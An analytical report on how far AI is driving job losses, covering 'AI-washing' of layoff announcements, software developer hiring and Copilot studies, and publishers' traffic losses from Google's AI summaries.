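Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 more in January 2026. Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* reports that the Guardian listed Amazon among employers that had explicitly linked cuts to AI. Days after the first round, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were due to the company's culture, meaning too many layers of management, and were not really driven by AI, at least not yet. Amazon was also preparing to spend about $200 billion in 2026, much of it on data centres. Challenger's total for cuts attributed to AI in October 2025 is large enough to include the first round, but January's total, about 7,600, is too small to include all of the second. Challenger may therefore have classified two rounds of the same reorganisation under different causes.

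In February 2026, Block, which runs the payment services Square and Cash App, cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that smaller teams using AI tools could do more. Block's announcement could account for most of the AI-attributed cuts in Challenger's count that month. But Block had also more than tripled its workforce between 2019 and 2023, partly through acquisitions, which gave it a strong reason to shrink apart from AI. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, groups Block with Snap and the software firm Atlassian as technology companies that have repeatedly cited AI for large cuts.

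Fortune (2025) collected several letters in which other software companies mentioned AI without claiming that it did the work of the people who left. Autodesk, which makes design software, cut 1,350 jobs, about 9% of its staff, partly to free money to "accelerate investments" in AI. Carl Eschenbach, chief executive of the personnel software maker Workday, told employees that demand for AI could bring "a new era of growth" for the company. That forecast about sales doesn't explain why particular people were no longer needed.

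When the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike announced that it was cutting 5% of its jobs, it said it wanted to invest more in AI. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, also wrote in the announcement that AI "flattens our hiring curve", which would explain hiring fewer people in future but not dismissing existing staff.

The most extreme case is IgniteTech, another software firm, whose chief executive, Eric Vaughan, replaced nearly 80% of the workforce after staff strongly resisted a company-wide push to use AI. AI clearly caused these job losses, but people lost their jobs because they refused to use the tools rather than because the tools could already do their work.

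Challenger's cuts series cannot show whether such companies later rehire, because it does not subtract new hires. The firm counts hiring plans separately. In May 2026, technology companies announced 38,242 cuts and plans to hire 11,250 people, the most planned hires of any industry. Many of the hires are presumably for different skills. A company that dismissed 1,000 support staff and hired 300 machine-learning engineers would add 1,000 to the cuts, although its workforce would shrink by only 700.

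### "AI-washing" and its opposite

According to Fortune (2026), the market research firm Forrester used the term "AI-washing" for two practices. A company may blame AI for layoffs it is making for other reasons, or it may lay people off early because it expects savings that AI has not yet produced. In the second case, workers still lose their jobs because of AI, even if the software turns out not to work and the employer has to fill the posts again.

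Employers have reasons to use AI as a pretext for job cuts. The consultancy Oxford Economics argued that blaming AI sends investors a better message than admitting to weak demand or past over-hiring, and suspected some firms of making bad news look better, in a report that Fortune (2026) covered. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, makes the same point in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, where he calls such announcements "the kind of thing investors want to hear". Executives who have spent heavily on AI are also under pressure to show that it has paid off.

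Challenger's totals offer some support for the view that employers are attributing to AI some cuts they would have made anyway and previously put down to "restructuring" or "economic conditions". Excluding government, employers announced about 669,000 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, down from about 863,000 a year earlier. Without the AI-attributed cuts, the total fell 35%, from 808,000 to 526,000. If employers had made as many cuts as before for other reasons and added cuts because of AI, the overall total should have risen.

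It would also have fallen if a drop in ordinary layoffs had hidden a real AI effect. The turnover survey supports this explanation only weakly, since total layoffs in 2026 have run about 3% below last year's monthly average. But most of those layoffs are at employers too small to appear in Challenger's figures, so the survey can't confirm or rule it out.

Economists who doubt the announcements also point to how slowly firms absorb new technology. About three years after ChatGPT's release, Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab called rapid displacement implausible because workforces do not adjust immediately to new technology. That argument weakens somewhat each year as firms have more time to reorganise and the tools improve. Elena Magrini of Lightcast, a labour-market data company, said in October 2026 that the labour data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. Her claim is about the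 whole economy, and it would hold even if every attribution to AI were true, because those cuts make up 0.7% of layoffs.

A third possibility, which Pooja Sriram of Barclays raised for finance, is that AI causes the layoff without doing any of the work. Some technology firms say they are moving money from wages to AI, and Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, told CBS News (2026) that whether or not AI was replacing the jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". Autodesk's cut fits this description, and Amazon's spending plans make it plausible there too. The difference may not matter much to the person dismissed, but it matters a lot for predicting future job losses. Cuts that pay for data centres should stop when the spending slows, while cuts that follow from automation should spread as the software improves.

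Employers also have reasons not to name AI when it is the cause. IgniteTech's experience suggests that staff who think they will lose their jobs to AI tools may refuse to use them, and companies need their help to work out which tasks the tools can do. Blaming AI can also upset customers and draw political attention, which "restructuring" is less likely to do. Through May 2026, employers gave a reason for all but 1,607 cuts. They attributed 52,249 to restructuring and 32,659 to cost-cutting, which together nearly match the 87,714 they attributed to AI. If AI caused a quarter of the cuts in those two groups, the AI total would be about a quarter higher.

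The largest omission from the count is probably the hiring that firms quietly stop doing. Because of AI-washing, Challenger's figures may well exaggerate AI's role in the layoffs they cover and still understate the number of jobs that AI has removed.

### Layoff notices and employer surveys

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs and plant closures. These notices are firmer evidence than press releases because they name a place, a date and a number of workers. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) reports notices covering more than 4,000 workers for December 2026. Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream has the most, with 2,346. The cable company Comcast has 875 across three locations, most of them in Philadelphia. But the notices cover a tiny part of the roughly 1.6 million layoffs in a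 typical month, and the standard form has no question about AI.

In March 2025, New York State added a box to its layoff notice form for employers to tick if technological innovation or automation contributed to the cuts. Bloomberg News reported early in 2026 that about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had filed notices since the change and that none had ticked the box.

The empty automation boxes on the notices have two plausible explanations. A sceptic can say that companies mention AI to impress shareholders but leave it off an official form, where a false answer could cause trouble. However, a company with automation to disclose could also decide that "economic" was close enough, since telling the state labour department about automation brings no benefit and might prompt further questions. The notices make it difficult to take every public announcement at face value,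 but they are poor evidence that automation played no part in any of the layoffs.

Employers have less reason to impress shareholders when they answer surveys, but surveys mostly measure expectations. Fortune reported in February 2026 that about 40% of employers expected to cut staff as AI automates tasks, although AI accounted for only 4.5% of the cuts announced the previous year. Finance chiefs in a study cited by CFO Brew expected fewer routine clerical roles and more skilled technical ones. Employers could make both changes largely by choosing whom to hire when someone leaves, and very little of that would appear in layoff notices or Challenger's monthly total.

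## Software developers and programmers

Unannounced cuts in hiring are easiest to study in software, because its workers tend to post their job histories on LinkedIn and its employers adopted AI tools early. In usage data that Anthropic released in February 2025, more than a third of requests to Claude concerned computer and mathematical work, nearly all of it coding, although those occupations account for only 3.4% of the US workforce. In the Federal Reserve paper *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) therefore expect any effect on jobs to appear first among people who write code.

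### Programmers and developers

Computer programmers write and test code to someone else's specification. Software developers also design the system and help decide what to build. In 2025 employers had 1,687,890 developers and 92,230 programmers, according to official figures reproduced in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026). The line between the two jobs is blurry in practice. Crane and Soto found that developers describe themselves as hands-on coders, although the government's task list suggests the job involves little coding.

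The household survey, in which people describe their own work, finds several times as many programmers as employers report. According to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), the number working full time fell 23%, from 422,000 in 2022 to 325,000 in 2024, then partly recovered to 352,000 in 2025. IntuitionLabs (2026) quotes a larger fall from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, with programmer employment down 27.5% between 2023 and 2025 and developer employment down 0.3%. FRED's yearly averages for programmers fell only 6% between those years. A month's sample probably includes a hundred or so programmers, so the size of the fall depends heavily on the start and end dates chosen.

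Programmer jobs have clearly declined, but AI did not start the decline. Bessen (2026) points out in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that employers have used the title "programmer" less and less for decades. Some of the people no longer counted as programmers are presumably doing similar work as "developers".

Developer employment has kept growing. Bessen, an economist at Boston University, counts a record 2.5 million developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when OpenAI released ChatGPT. This count is well above the employers' figure, probably because it too comes from the household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that growth will continue at a slower pace, adding 267,700 developer jobs between 2024 and 2034, or about 1.5% a year.

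Crane and Soto studied a broader group of "coders", about 3.7% of all workers, that also includes database administrators, web developers and some scientists. Their number grew about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterwards. In the industries that employ the most coders, growth fell from 6% a year to roughly zero.

To check whether coders had just been concentrated in slow-growing industries, Crane and Soto calculated how many there would have been if every industry had kept coders at a constant share of its staff. Under this assumption, a bank whose workforce grew 5% would also have 5% more coders. Actual coder employment matched this calculation closely until the pandemic and then fell behind, more so after ChatGPT's release. The gap widened by about three percentage points a year, which would come to roughly half a million jobs by early 2026.

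Something specific to coders therefore slowed their hiring, but the method cannot show that it was AI. Coders' share of staff would also have fallen at firms that had hired too many of them in 2021 or faced a new tax on employing them.

### What coding tools take over

Most of the research covers GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that went on sale to large companies in January 2023. It suggested the next line or a whole function, drafted tests, and answered questions about existing code. By 2026 the leading tools had become agents, which can scope a task, write the change, run the tests and try again if they fail. Mar Carpanelli, who leads AI research at LinkedIn's economics institute, described this change in a 2026 interview with Amor, *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*. The strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled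 person a day or more.

Coding is only part of a developer's job. Raymond and Dillon, of MIT and Microsoft Research, used a language model to estimate, from LinkedIn descriptions of technical jobs that began between 2018 and 2022, how much of each job was writing, testing, documenting, explaining or debugging code. The estimates were 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers, 22% for quality-assurance engineers and 7% for systems engineers. The rest includes deciding how a system should work, agreeing on the design with other teams and taking responsibility for the system when it breaks.

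These shares are based on what people wrote about their jobs, which may differ from how they spend their days. But if the 47% is roughly right, a tool that halved coding time would cut a software engineer's total hours by just under a quarter. The measured effects of the early tools vary widely. *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 brief from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), cites one experiment in which programmers with Copilot finished a task 56% faster and another in which the gain ranged from 10% to 30%, depending on the firm. Checking and fixing the tool's code reduces the gain, and an agent that also plans and tests its own work should increase it.

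### Fewer hours per feature, more features

Whether developers lose their jobs when software gets cheaper depends on how many more features customers buy in response.

A hypothetical firm builds 100 features a year. Each takes 100 hours of a developer's time at $120 an hour, or $12,000. Hosting, sales and management add $8,000, so the firm charges $20,000 per feature. It needs 10,000 hours of developer time a year, or about five full-time developers. If AI cuts the work on each feature to 80 hours and the firm passes on the whole saving, the price falls 12% to $17,600. The firm then has to sell 125 features a year to keep five developers busy.

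Economists measure customers' response by the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price.

| Elasticity | Features sold | Hours needed | Full-time developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 107 | 8,500 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 114 | 9,100 | 4.5 |
| 1.75 | 125 | 10,000 | 5.0 |
| 2.5 | 138 | 11,000 | 5.5 |

Employment stays the same only if the price elasticity of demand is about 1.75. If developers' pay were the firm's only cost, an elasticity of 1 would be enough, because the price would fall by the full 20%. The smaller the share of pay in the price, the higher the elasticity needed to keep employment steady. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, the price doesn't change, sales stay at 100 and it needs only four developers.

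Bessen argues that demand for software has for decades been responsive enough for employment to grow as productivity rose. Output per developer rose 150% between 2003 and 2025, but total output grew faster. Since 2022, productivity growth has sped up from 3.9% to 6.0% a year, while real output has grown about 9.3% a year. At those rates, employment should grow about 3% a year. In Bessen's data, however, headcount rose by nearly a fifth in just over three years, which is faster than that, so at least one of the series is rough. Software output is also hard to adjust for price changes, and any error in that adjustment would distort the productivity figures.

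The historical record is reassuring only if demand for software keeps pace with productivity. Past productivity gains came over two decades, which gave customers time to find uses for cheaper software. Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to be elastic in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products. If AI raises productivity by 50% in two or three years, employment could fall before demand catches up.

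Demand can also stop growing as prices fall. In Bessen's example, automation removed most of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the 19th century, but employment grew for over a century because people bought so much more cloth. By the middle of the 20th century people had enough cloth that lower prices no longer brought in many extra sales, and employment fell. Bessen sees no sign of this in software yet. The argument could also fail if the extra software needs no people to make it. Bessen expects people to go on designing products and checking that the software matches the design, at least in the near future. AI agents that test their own work have already taken over some of the checking.

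### Developers by age

The growth in developer jobs has gone to older workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks employment each month in records from the payroll company ADP. In its July 2026 release, the number of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen a long way since November 2022. The next-youngest groups had shrunk modestly, and the older groups had grown. The original payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which used the same kind of records, put the fall among the youngest developers at nearly 20% by July 2025. (The same study found a weaker version of this pattern across exposed occupations in general.)

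This is compatible with record employment because few workers are that young. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of all workers in the lab's sample in November 2022. If the share was the same among developers, 74 of every 1,000 were in that age group, and a 20% fall removed about 15 of them. The number of other developers had to grow by only 1.6%, from 926, to make up the loss.

Ageing widens the gap. About a quarter of people aged 22 to 25 leave that age group every year, whether or not they change jobs. If a firm stops hiring graduates, its youngest group will therefore empty within four years while its older groups grow, even if it dismisses nobody. The 2021 hiring boom also makes the fall look steeper, because firms had unusually many young developers at the start of the comparison.

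The lab follows only the roughly 25,000 firms that have used ADP for five years, so a graduate who joins a two-year-old start-up does not appear in its records. This gap matters more for software than for most trades. A start-up boom could account for some of the missing young developers, but it would have to be large to explain a fall of this size. The lab reports a correlation and does not claim that AI caused the fall.

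AI could plausibly harm beginners most because of how firms divide work. Junior developers tend to get well-defined coding tasks that a manager can easily specify, hand over and check. Senior developers' coding is mixed with design decisions and responsibility for other people's work, which are harder to hand to a tool. Senior developers can also use AI to do small tasks they once gave to juniors. Raymond and Dillon count this shift in tasks as a third effect, alongside the saving in hours and the growth in demand, and it can reduce junior hiring even when a firm's total work is growing.

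Firms also have good reasons to adjust by hiring less. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, firms that dismiss experienced staff pay severance, damage morale and lose the knowledge that makes AI useful.

### Two studies of Copilot

The payroll records do not show which firms use AI. Two studies do, and they appear to contradict each other.

Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, combined LinkedIn career data with GitHub's licence records for about 26,000 firms from 2018 to 2024. Firms that adopted Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month than similar firms that did not. The difference came mainly from entry-level hiring, as adopters were 6.6% more likely to hire a junior engineer with no management duties. Their new recruits also listed about 5% more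 skills outside programming, such as communication and project management, and no fewer coding skills.

Firms choose whether to buy Copilot, so the team had to allow for differences between adopters and non-adopters. It gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters and also modelled how adopters' hiring would have changed without the tool. The method gives the right answer if either step is right, but it can still be wrong if adopters differ in some way that the data do not record, such as having an ambitious plan for a new product. The researchers found no evidence in share prices that adopters had been on a better financial path. Effects were larger at firms that bought more licences, although a firm planning to expand its engineering team might also buy more licences. Carpanelli told Amor that early adopters are not a random sample and that the hiring result "deserves a fresh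 look with new data".

Raymond and Dillon used the timing of contract reviews to get around the problem that firms choose whether to adopt AI. They studied 5,414 large firms that already stored their code on GitHub. Each had a contract review with GitHub on a date set before Copilot existed. A large company's lawyers, security staff and buyers all have to approve new software, and the review already brought them together, so firms with early reviews tended to buy Copilot sooner. A year after the review, these firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and they were hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month.

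The date of the review led only about a fifth of firms to buy Copilot when they otherwise would not have. If those firms account for the whole fall in hiring, their technical hiring fell by about 29%, but this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 61% to a rise of 9%. The 7.6% figure is more reliable, though it is only just statistically significant by the usual test.

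The evidence fits an effect of AI on coding better than a general cut in hiring. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40% at firms that bought Copilot because of the contract review, with no clear change for experienced engineers or for systems and infrastructure engineers. Accountant hiring did not fall. Contract reviews held before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, which counts against the idea that firms reset their budgets at review time. Departures did not rise detectably, so firms adjusted through hiring. They also became choosier about senior recruits, who had about 1.3 more years since graduating than before.

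The average firm in the study had 823 technical staff and hired about 18 a month. Hiring 7.6% fewer means about 16 fewer hires a year, or 2% of the technical workforce. A drop that small would barely show in total employment figures, but it could decide whether a particular graduate gets a job.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Baird and colleagues measured whether a firm hired anyone in a given month. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in that measure, but they did find a fall in the number of hires. A company that went from ten recruits a month to six would show no change on the first measure and a 40% fall on the second. The samples also differ. The firms in the natural experiment had more than 8,000 employees on average, and smaller companies may find it easier to turn cheaper coding into new products and jobs.

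Differences between firms that chose to buy Copilot and those that didn't may explain some of the remaining gap between the studies' results, but probably not all of it. Raymond and Dillon found that eventual adopters had been growing faster before Copilot went on sale, which would make the tool look better for jobs than it is. Yet their own simple before-and-after comparisons showed higher headcount but lower hiring among adopters. Commercial interest doesn't explain the disagreement, since GitHub, LinkedIn and Microsoft Research all belong to Microsoft. The natural experiment is the better evidence on cause and effect at large firms. Its data end in June 2025, before agents were in wide use, so neither study measures the tools developers have now.

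### Job postings since 2020

Software job adverts have fluctuated much more than software employment. The job site Indeed's index of US software postings more than doubled between February 2020 and early 2022. It then dropped steeply, and by mid-2025 was about a third below its pre-pandemic level. The fall began months before ChatGPT's release, and most of it came before coding assistants were in common use.

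Postings have since recovered somewhat. SIEPR's brief cites Indeed research from July 2026 showing that adverts for developers grew faster than those for other occupations over the previous year. *Software job openings surge this year defying AI fears* (2026) reports that the hiring-data firm TrueUp, which tracks about 9,000 technology companies, counted over 67,000 software engineering openings in 2026, a three-year high and about 30% more than at the start of the year. This count leaves out the many developers who work for banks, manufacturers and government.

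Falling software prices could explain the recovery in postings, as could the AI boom itself, since companies building AI systems need engineers. Postings rose during the period when coding agents became able to complete whole tasks. If agents were only replacing developers, postings should have fallen faster.

In the Copilot experiment, technical postings fell 14% in the year after a contract review while the time each stayed open did not change, so firms were looking for fewer people rather than struggling to find them. The content of jobs is changing as well. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) scored the share of tasks that AI could speed up in each advert in a sample of 9.4 million from the US, covering all industries from January 2021 to June 2025. That share fell from the third quarter of 2023. About half of the fall came from firms advertising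 fewer jobs with a high share of these tasks, and about two fifths from firms rewriting the tasks in the jobs they still advertised. Senior adverts changed mainly in the first way, while junior adverts changed in both.

### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax and offshoring

The start of the hiring slowdown closely matches the rise in interest rates. Among the firms in Raymond and Dillon's study, monthly technical hiring rose from 2.5% of staff to 3.0% during 2021, then began falling in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve started raising rates and ten months before Copilot arrived. Firms that never bought Copilot also cut hiring, from 2.7% of staff a month in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Other AI tools could account for some of that decline, but Copilot had few rivals among large companies at the time.

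The effects of over-hiring are hard to separate from those of higher interest rates, because the boom ended as borrowing became more expensive. Firms that later bought Copilot had a sharper surge in 2021 and a sharper fall in 2022 than other firms, which fits a correction. But a correction should end once firms no longer have too many staff. The lab's records show losses among young workers in exposed occupations still deepening in 2026, four years after the boom, while employment of older developers grew. Remote work may also have hurt beginners, who learn more slowly away from their colleagues. SIEPR cites evidence that hiring in jobs people can do from home shifted towards experienced workers after the pandemic.

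A change in tax law raised the cost of employing developers at almost the same time. Until 2022, American companies could deduct developers' pay from their taxable income immediately. From then on they had to spread the deduction over five years, or fifteen for work done abroad, and could deduct only a tenth of domestic pay in the first year. Under the new rule, a small firm with $1 million in sales and $1 million in domestic developers' pay would have made no profit but had a taxable profit of $900,000, and would have owed $189,000 at the 21% corporate rate. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in July 2025.

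Postings began falling in 2022 and recovered after the reversal, which fits a tax effect, but interest rates, over-hiring and the AI boom could produce much the same pattern. The tax rule covered pay at every level of seniority, so it doesn't directly explain why the youngest workers lost out, though firms short of cash often freeze hiring first. It also cannot explain the Copilot result, because it applied to early-review and late-review firms at the same time.

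Offshoring would reduce American jobs even without AI, and AI might encourage it by helping engineers abroad understand a company's systems. Raymond and Dillon tested the second possibility at the 4,509 firms in their sample that had staff in India. After a contract review, firms' hiring of technical workers fell slightly more in India than in their home country, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate shift in either direction. The estimates also don't cover companies that were moving work to India for reasons unrelated to Copilot. The tax rule's fifteen-year wait made such moves less attractive between 2022 and 2025.

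Raymond and Dillon also estimated how much of the hiring slowdown Copilot could explain. Technical hiring at the firms they studied fell 29% between 2022 and 2024, from about 55 recruits a quarter to 39. Copilot accounts for 10% of that fall if they count only the average effect of a contract review, and 19% if they count only the buyers that adopted it because of the review. It accounts for 51% if every firm that bought Copilot cut hiring as sharply as those buyers did. That is the strongest assumption, because firms that rushed to buy Copilot may have responded quite differently. So about half or more of the slowdown up to 2024 probably had other causes, which could include other AI tools.

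### Fewer computer science students

Students seem to be reacting too. Enrolment in US computer science programmes fell in autumn 2026, and graduate programmes have been losing students faster than undergraduate ones.

Undergraduates may be choosing other subjects because entry-level coding jobs are scarce, though enrolment figures don't record their reasons. Graduate computing courses depend heavily on students from abroad, so visa policy may explain part of the larger fall in graduate enrolment.

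The fall in computing enrolment does little for people looking for work now. Most students who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2030, and until then employers will be choosing among the larger classes that enrolled when computing was booming. Those larger classes help explain the fierce competition for each opening, but not the fall in the number of young developers on payrolls, since more graduates should mean more young developers in work. If demand for software keeps growing and firms still want experienced developers in the 2030s, they may have trained too few.

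## Journalism, publishing and film

AI can threaten media jobs in two ways. It can do tasks such as drafting articles, translating books, drawing illustrations, dubbing films and making visual effects. It can also answer readers' questions so that they don't visit a publisher's site, which puts all the publisher's jobs at risk. A media company can therefore lose jobs to AI without using it, whereas in software AI affects jobs mainly through the companies and developers that use it.

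### Job cuts at news organisations

US news organisations announced 2,450 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, up 9% from 2,254 a year earlier, according to the Challenger count that Blumenfeld reports. All media companies, including news, announced 6,305 cuts, down 63% from 17,163. Media cuts outside news therefore fell 74%, from about 14,900 to about 3,900.

Neither change is strong evidence about AI's effect on jobs. The rise in news is 196 job cuts, less than half the 431 that news employers announced in November alone. Cuts may have fallen elsewhere only because companies made their large ones in 2025. The totals also depend on how Challenger classifies employers. Tobitt's *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (2026), a running list in the trade magazine Press Gazette, includes staff at Sherwood News, which belongs to a financial technology company. Challenger may have counted those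 journalists under another industry.

### How many readers AI summaries take

In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that usually sit above its list of links. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, tracked visits to 30 newspaper publishers' sites. In the 18 months between ChatGPT's release and the launch of AI Overviews, direct visits fell somewhat, but visits from search held steady. After the launch, both fell. However, Google also changed how it ranks sites in August 2024, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI Overviews from that of the ranking change.

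The Pew Research Center found that people clicked on a link in 8% of searches that produced an AI summary and 15% of those that did not, according to EMARKETER's *Google AI Overviews decrease referral traffic as much as 25%*. But Google may show summaries mostly for simple questions, for which people would have clicked on fewer links anyway.

Agarwal and Sen avoided both problems with an experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed the AI summaries and moved the links up to fill the space. A second group saw Google as usual, and a third was sent to Google's chatbot-style AI Mode.

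Summaries came up in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.61 unpaid links when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when it did not, a fall of 38%. Where Google produced no summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that they were otherwise alike. People who saw summaries did not search more often to compensate, and those whose summaries were hidden rated their searches just as highly. A revision in June 2026 put the fall in clicks at 39.8%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Links inside the summaries don't make up the difference, since Agarwal and Sen found that they drew only about 8% of all clicks.

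The effect across all searches is smaller, because more than half produce no summary. If searches without summaries normally lead to as many clicks each as the rest, summaries cut total clicks by about 16% (42% of 38%). The experiment did not cover phones or people who have switched from Google to a chatbot, so AI's total effect on publishers could be larger.

Publishers' own records show falls of very different sizes in visits from Google. Digital Content Next, an American trade body, surveyed 19 of its members over eight weeks in May and June 2025. Digiday reports that the median fall from a year earlier was 10%, with 7% for news brands and 14% for the others. A study of eight British publishing groups by their trade body, the AOP, found a fall of 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, calculates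 that if that rate continued, Google would send half as many readers by late 2027.

One quarter is a poor basis for such a forecast. Over the same three months, visits to sports pages rose 37% and visits to travel pages rose 22%, probably because of the time of year. The differences between kinds of article are more informative. Visits from Google to how-to guides fell by more than 20%, while visits to ordinary news reports fell 4% and visits to opinion pieces rose 4%. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were taking readers, because a summary can replace a how-to guide more easily than it can replace a particular columnist.

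Small sites seem to have lost the most. Visits from search fell 60% over two years at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, and 47% at sites with up to 100,000, according to figures from the web-analytics company Chartbeat reported by Neowin. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the music site Stereogum blamed Google's AI summaries for the loss of 70% of its advertising revenue, and that the travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic. Such closures barely show up in employment statistics because the people who run these sites often work for themselves.

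The decline may be slowing. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026), a marketing agency's study of 53 brands, found that the share of people clicking through from Google stopped falling in early 2026, contrary to the agency's forecast. But the brands are the agency's clients rather than news publishers, and a stable click-through rate would not bring back the readers publishers have already lost.

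Publishers have had little success in defending themselves. Zhao and Berman found that about three quarters of the leading publishers had asked AI companies not to send crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to their sites. In the six weeks after making this request, their traffic fell about 7% relative to that of publishers that had not made it, perhaps because chatbots stopped mentioning them. After about 20 weeks, the estimated effect is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

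### Publishers that blame lost traffic

Business Insider told employees on 2 December 2026 that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Christian Baesler, wrote that search and social media were sending "less reliable traffic" and that AI was answering more and more questions directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Business Insider to cut 25% of staff*). The company had already cut 21% in May 2025, when its previous chief executive warned that 70% of the business was sensitive to swings in traffic. Without any hiring in between, the two rounds would leave it with about 59% of the staff it had before the first.

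Business Insider is a clear case of jobs lost because readership fell, but AI summaries can't account for all of the fall. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the site's search traffic dropped 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and Google had no AI Overviews for the first two of those three years.

Future, a British magazine company, cut jobs in the autumn of 2026 for the second time that year, after 45 editorial redundancies in January. Its chief executive, Kevin Li Ying, told staff that the changes in the industry were "primarily driven by the decline in search". Tobitt (2026), in *Fresh redundancies at Future as tech brands hurt by AI Overviews*, reports that the British audience of one of its titles, Tom's Guide, had fallen 55% from its level before AI Overviews arrived. Future reportedly laid off all the staff of another site, Android Central, but says it will keep publishing the site.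 These sites specialise in buying advice and technical help, and technology was the worst-hit subject in the AOP study, with a fall of 28% in a quarter.

Figures from Reach, which owns the Mirror, the Express and dozens of local papers, show how losing visits affects revenue. In the first half of 2026, visits from Google fell 55% and its website audience fell 40%, as Tobitt reported in *Reach moves away from 'volume' as traffic, revenue and share price plunge* (2026). Digital revenue fell only 11%. The company earned 49% more per thousand page views, which would account almost exactly for the smaller fall in revenue if page views also fell 40% (0.60 × 1.49 = 0.89).

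The 55% fall is larger than AI Overviews alone should have caused. Based on the average effect in the experiment, clicks would have fallen by only about 40% even if every search leading to a Reach site had produced a summary. Google was already showing many summaries in 2025, so only the increase since then could have affected the comparison. Changes in Google's ranking, or readers moving to chatbots, may explain the rest.

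Reach's print revenue, which search traffic hardly affects, fell 8%, so the company would have had a reason to cut costs even if its websites had kept all their readers. In September it announced plans to cut about 220 editorial jobs and create 60, a net loss of about 160 (Tobitt, 2026, *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs*). The new jobs are mostly meant to bring in subscriptions and make longer videos, which depend less on people arriving from a search.

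### AI in the newsroom

There is less evidence that AI is doing journalists' work. Keierleber (2026) reports in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* that the American newspaper company told employees in November 2026 that the local journalism it had long relied on was no longer a viable business. McClatchy's plan to use AI came after its newsrooms had shrunk, so it doesn't show that AI shrank them.

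The Telegraph, a British newspaper, announced up to 100 job cuts in October 2026 as it set out to become a "global, AI-powered" business. But Axel Springer, the German company that also owns Business Insider, had bought the paper less than four months earlier. *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs* (Brooker, 2026) quotes a memo to staff about the need for faster decisions and a simpler organisation, which a new owner might well want even without AI. The paper had also spent three years waiting for a buyer, with little ability to invest.

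AI can speed up some newsroom tasks. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) describes an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which people did writing tasks typical of their jobs, some of them with ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT were faster by 0.8 standard deviations, which means an average writer using it would finish sooner than nearly four in five of those without it. Their texts were also better by 0.4 standard deviations. The experiment didn't cover finding a story, getting people to talk or taking responsibility for a claim about a named person.

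Zhao and Berman found no sign that publishers used the savings to publish more, as software firms may do when code gets cheaper. The number of new article pages at the newspapers they studied fell moderately, while the sites added images, interactive features and advertising. If readers want no more articles than before, faster writing means fewer hours of work for writers.

The same study has the most direct evidence on hiring. Zhao and Berman sorted the publishers' job adverts into editorial work, such as writing and editing, and everything else. Total adverts fell after the pandemic hiring boom, but editorial adverts fell more slowly than the rest, and their share of the total rose in several periods after ChatGPT's release. They estimate that publishers advertised about 7.6 more editorial jobs than they would have if editorial adverts had followed the same path as other adverts.

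That estimate probably exaggerates the strength of editorial hiring because it compares numbers of adverts, not percentages. Suppose a publisher advertises 10 editorial jobs and 40 others each month, then cuts both by a fifth. Editorial adverts fall by 2 and the others by 8, so the method would report an editorial gain of 6 even though both fell at the same rate. The rising share is better evidence because it doesn't have this flaw, but it could rise because publishers were closing print works and advertising departments. The result still counts against the idea that publishers responded to ChatGPT by cutting writers first. It is little evidence about newsrooms in late 2026, and it can't show the effect of lost readers, because losing readers reduces hiring of every kind.

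### Film and television

Axios attributes the job losses in film and sound recording, about a third of the information sector's total, to mergers, the end of the streaming boom and the loss of production to other countries. Mergers can cut jobs without AI, since two studios that combine need only one legal department and one marketing team. They also have a single budget for new shows instead of competing for them, so writers and crews outside the company lose work too.

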